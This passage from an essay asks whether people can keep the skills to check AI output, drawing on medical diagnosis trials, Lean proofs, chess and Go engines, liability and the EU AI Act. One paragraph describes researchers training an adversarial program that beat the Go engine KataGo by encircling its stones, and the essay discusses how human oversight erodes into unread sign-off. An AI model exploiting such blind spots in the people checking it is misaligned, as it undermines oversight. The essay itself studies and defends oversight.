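The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have favored their own approach. Both papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one. More capable models have also come out since. Still, the study is a fairly direct case of people finding serious errors in a field where they do the work themselves.

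The evidence from medical diagnosis is much less favorable to human checkers. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that asks questions and orders tests to diagnose simulated cases. It solved 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, relays the objection that hospitals normally give the hardest cases to specialists or teams. This is a fair objection to the 36 percent figure, but many patients see a generalist first.

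A doctor who is right less often than the system can still improve its results by being choosy about when to overrule it. Let a be the share of cases the system gets right, c the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the doctor spoils. Checking raises accuracy when

(1 − a) × c > a × s.

Suppose the doctor corrects 30 percent of the errors.

| System's accuracy | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors corrected | Share of correct answers the doctor can spoil before checking does harm |
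|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 170 | 51 | 6.1% |
| 95% | 50 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 0.3% |

A doctor who wrongly overrules one correct answer in fifty would improve the first system and make the other two worse. So a checker must become more skilled, or more reluctant to overrule the system, as it improves.

Doctors don't yet seem good at checking AI's diagnoses. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors scored a median of 76 percent on written cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Sánchez's explanation is that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a doctor can check a spot marked on a scan by looking at it. The trial did not test this explanation.

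The formula leaves out two advantages that doctors have in a real hospital. They can order another test instead of overruling the system, so a false alarm may waste only time and money. They can also examine the patient and discover that the system was given a wrong medical history, which can't easily happen in a simulated case built from a finished report.

Mathematics has gone furthest toward checking work without experts. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees were 99 percent certain that the proof was right but couldn't check all of its computer calculations. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could verify every step. AI systems now write research-level proofs in this form. Once the checking program accepts a proof, a mathematician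 adds almost nothing by rereading its steps.

Somebody still has to check that the program verified the right claim. In Lean, a popular language for such proofs, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the author declares both as natural numbers. A careless statement can therefore turn a hard theorem into an easy and useless one. Spotting this requires a mathematician, but it is much less work than reading the proof. Lawyers and radiologists have no program that can verify work this way, and neither did the authors who graded the agents' papers.

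### How narrow expertise is

If experience helps people check AI, it matters how far experience in one task carries over to another. Psychologists have mostly found that it doesn't carry far. In the late 1970s Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon trained a student to repeat strings of digits. After about 230 hours of practice he could recall almost 80 digits, up from seven at the start. When they gave him letters instead, he could recall about six.

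Expertise can be narrow even within a profession. Arthur Elstein and colleagues found in the 1970s that a doctor's performance on one case poorly predicted how well they did on another. Studies have also given little support to claims that learning an art or a game trains the mind in general. In 2017, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed research on whether chess and music lessons improve children's schoolwork or reasoning, and reported that the effects were close to zero in the better-designed studies.

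Doing an activity seems to make people better judges of that same activity. In 2008 Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues showed professional basketball players, coaches and sports journalists films of free throws, stopped each film partway, and asked whether the ball would go in. The players answered earlier and more accurately than the coaches and journalists, who had also watched many shots. This gives some support to Bainbridge's claim that useful knowledge of a process comes from using it, although predicting a throw is very different from auditing a diagnosis.

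Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people can develop it only where reliable cues exist and feedback lets them learn those cues. Potters have both, since every kiln load shows them what a glaze does, but this teaches them only about glazes. Maya, the accountant, could catch the errors in her AI-built dashboard, but skill at pottery would not have helped anyone find them.

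Craftwork may also teach patience and high standards, which would help in any kind of checking. The studies of chess and music lessons don't rule this out, because they measured schoolwork and reasoning. But checking also takes knowledge of the subject, and someone who can't read a brain scan will miss the bleeding however patient they are.

### Can a grandmaster judge an engine's move?

Chess is the closest we have to a completed test of whether demand can keep a skill alive. Chess engines, programs that play and analyze the game, have been better than people for over twenty years, yet audiences still pay to watch people play, and young players still learn the game. By the opening argument's standard, demand has kept the skill alive. If that were enough for oversight, top players should be able to tell when an engine has gone wrong.

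The best chess engines have ratings of around 3,600 on computer lists, and the best human players are rated a little over 2,800. The two lists aren't strictly comparable, but a gap of 800 points means the weaker side should expect about one point from every hundred games, counting a draw as half. When a grandmaster and an engine disagree about an ordinary position, the grandmaster is nearly always wrong.

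Garry Kasparov misjudged a machine even when the two were about equally strong. Late in the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, the computer made a strange move. Kasparov won the game, but he and his team decided that the move showed extraordinary foresight. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program choose the move at random.

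Working well with a chess engine also turned out to be a somewhat different skill from playing well. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. The amateurs were apparently better at choosing which lines the programs should examine and at deciding what to do when the programs disagreed. Engines have improved so much since then that a human partner, whether amateur or grandmaster, probably adds little in a normal game.

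Grandmasters can learn from a stronger machine, though. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified ideas that the chess program AlphaZero used but that were rare in human games. They showed four leading grandmasters positions illustrating these ideas, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions, although the sample was very small and some of the gain may have come from practice with the format. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined millions of moves by professional Go players and found that the players' decisions improved after AI overtook them. So these programs have probably made human experts better players without making them able to supervise the programs.

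Go also provides the best example of a flaw that people can understand. A group including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program to attack KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, and it won more than 97 percent of its games by slowly surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the group, learned the trick and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer. Any decent player could see that the stones were in danger. But professionals had played and studied these programs for years without finding the weakness that the attacking program exposed.

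People who understood Go were still useful, since they could check that a blunder was real and explain what had gone wrong. Their skill helped in the search for errors but could not replace it. Board games are also easier to supervise than most jobs, because the rules determine who won. A doctor or a lawyer may never learn which of their disagreements with an AI system were justified.

### Which occupations earn a premium

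For each of eight groups, the table shows the evidence that buyers pay more because a person did the work, and how useful the skill is for checking AI. The last column is a judgment based on the research above, since nobody has tested the groups side by side.

| Occupation | Evidence of a premium for human work | Who pays | Use in checking AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | People prefer handmade goods, especially as gifts for loved ones | Individual buyers | Almost none |
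| Novelist | Readers mark down AI writing but offered about as much money for it | Readers, through publishers | Judging fiction and style, but not facts or code |
| Live musician | Strong, since fans pay for concerts despite cheap recordings | Ticket buyers | Almost none outside music |
| Nurse | Patients want human contact, but nobody has separated its price from that of expertise | Hospitals, insurers and governments | High at the bedside |
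| Radiologist | Little, since most patients want a doctor who uses AI and never meet the person reading the scan | Hospitals, insurers and governments | High |
| Lawyer | Clients pay for responsibility and reputation, and many resist paying for beginners | Companies and individuals | High for contracts and legal advice |
| Programmer | None found, and buyers offered more for AI-designed games than for human ones | Employers | High, including for checking AI systems themselves |
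| Mathematician | None found | Universities and governments | High for informal arguments and for the wording of formal claims |

The evidence that buyers pay more for human work is strongest for the skills that are least useful for overseeing AI. This is probably because buyers care who did the work when the person is part of what they are buying, as with a singer or a gift. Someone who wants a contract that holds up in court has little reason to pay more for a human one if an AI system's is as good. But contracts, code and diagnoses are also where an unnoticed mistake does the most damage, so checking AI's work matters more there than it does for songs.

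Much of the checking of AI is also hidden from customers. Patients meet their surgeon and may choose a hospital because of her, but few know who audits the software that reads their scans. A hospital that cut the auditing would not lose patients until something went badly wrong, and it might not lose any even then.

Nursing is the most important exception, because a nurse who keeps a patient company can also notice a change in the patient's breathing. The time that patients value therefore also builds the nurse's skill. Family doctors may be a second exception, because many patients want a doctor to do the thinking. A therapist who sees clients is also well placed to judge whether a chatbot's reply could hurt one of them.

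Even in these jobs, demand could preserve human companionship without preserving expertise, since people in the empathy experiments often chose untrained humans. A hospital could hire cheerful attendants and leave clinical judgment to software, and many patients might not notice.

### Paying somebody to be responsible

Customers who don't care whether a person did the work may still want a person to be accountable for it. McGurk and Khachaturov use the term accountability labor for work whose value comes from someone bearing the risk of their own judgment. To replace this labor, an AI system would have to produce equally good answers, and it or the company behind it would also have to take on the liability. Unlike demand for handmade pots, this demand is concentrated in law, medicine, finance and engineering, where oversight needs experts.

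Whether demand for a lawyer's signature keeps lawyers expert depends on how much liability for errors costs the firm. Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 1 percent of the contracts it drafts, and each error costs the firm $100,000. The expected loss is $1,000 per contract. A lawyer who catches half of the errors saves the firm an average of $500 per contract, so a real check is worth $400 of the lawyer's time. If a better system makes errors in only 0.1 percent of contracts, the same $400 check saves $50. The firm would do better to have the lawyer sign without reading and to insure against the errors.

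If the law still requires a lawyer's signature, the lawyer keeps the job. But after ten years of signing contracts unread, the lawyer may no longer be able to check one, and the few errors that remain by then are the hardest to find. The firm has acted sensibly throughout, and its clients may even be better off on average. The loss appears only when the AI system starts to fail in a new way and the firm needs a lawyer who can recognize the failure.

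Courts could push in the other direction by asking whether the person who signed had checked the work. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following bad advice from AI or for rejecting good advice, and reports that England's public health service now faces a few negligence cases that name AI as a possible factor. If doctors have to give their own reasons for accepting a recommendation, they have some incentive to keep the skills they need to form those reasons. McGurk and Khachaturov want records of work done with AI to distinguish the person who exercised final judgment from the person who bore the liability. When those are different people, a client could at least see that the signature is not evidence of a check.

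Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Companies must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies someone by their face or other physical traits, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

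Another article of the Act requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It sets no minimum amount of practice and no test of what those people can do without the system. A company could probably comply by assigning an employee who has taken a course on the software but has never done the job the software automates. Contracts drafted for private clients and most computer code fall outside the high-risk category. These duties were to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

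Requirements for human oversight can also do harm. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies with such requirements. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the promise of a human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. The experiments with radiologists give his argument some support. If a law has an inexperienced reader check an AI system's work, that person can be blamed for the system's mistakes but may agree with most of them.

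### Practice that the law requires

Aviation regulators go further and make pilots practice. Autopilots do most of the flying on airliners, and a crew may have to take over with no warning. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched itself off, the crew let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. Since 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practice flying by hand in simulators, in situations such as stalls and unreliable speed readings.

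The training rule works even if passengers don't care about it. Every airline has to pay for the training, so none can undercut the others by skipping it, and passengers cover the cost in their fares. Buyers who pay a premium for human-made goods choose which skills to support by taste, whereas a regulator can pick the skill that matters in an emergency.

The regulator still has to choose the right skills. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator without parts of its automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practiced them. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Overseeing AI consists largely of this kind of thinking, so a rule that required practice only in the manual part of a job could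 miss most of what people lose.

Medicine already has some practice requirements, but regulators wrote them before AI could do much of the work. American doctors who read mammograms must interpret at least 960 examinations every two years to stay qualified. Examinations count whether or not software marked them first, so a radiologist could meet the requirement for a whole career without reading one unaided.

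Reserving some cases for unaided work may not be enough either. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and those were the ones in which detection fell. If the fall was real, regular practice didn't prevent it. Measuring each doctor's unaided results might help by giving doctors a reason to keep looking carefully. Airlines do something similar when they test pilots in simulators. Sánchez proposes audits of unassisted competence, though nobody has shown that they would work. Audits also wouldn't open jobs for beginners, and employers in some professions have been hiring fewer of them.

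Radiologists could practice reading mammograms without AI and still keep most of the reduction in workload that it brings. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If radiologists read a tenth of the mammograms without AI, readings would still fall by about 40 percent. But at the trial's rates, doctors would find about 14 fewer cancers for every 10,000 women in that tenth. A clinic could avoid this by having radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's marks. That would take more of their time, but it would give them practice and show the clinic what they can still find without help.
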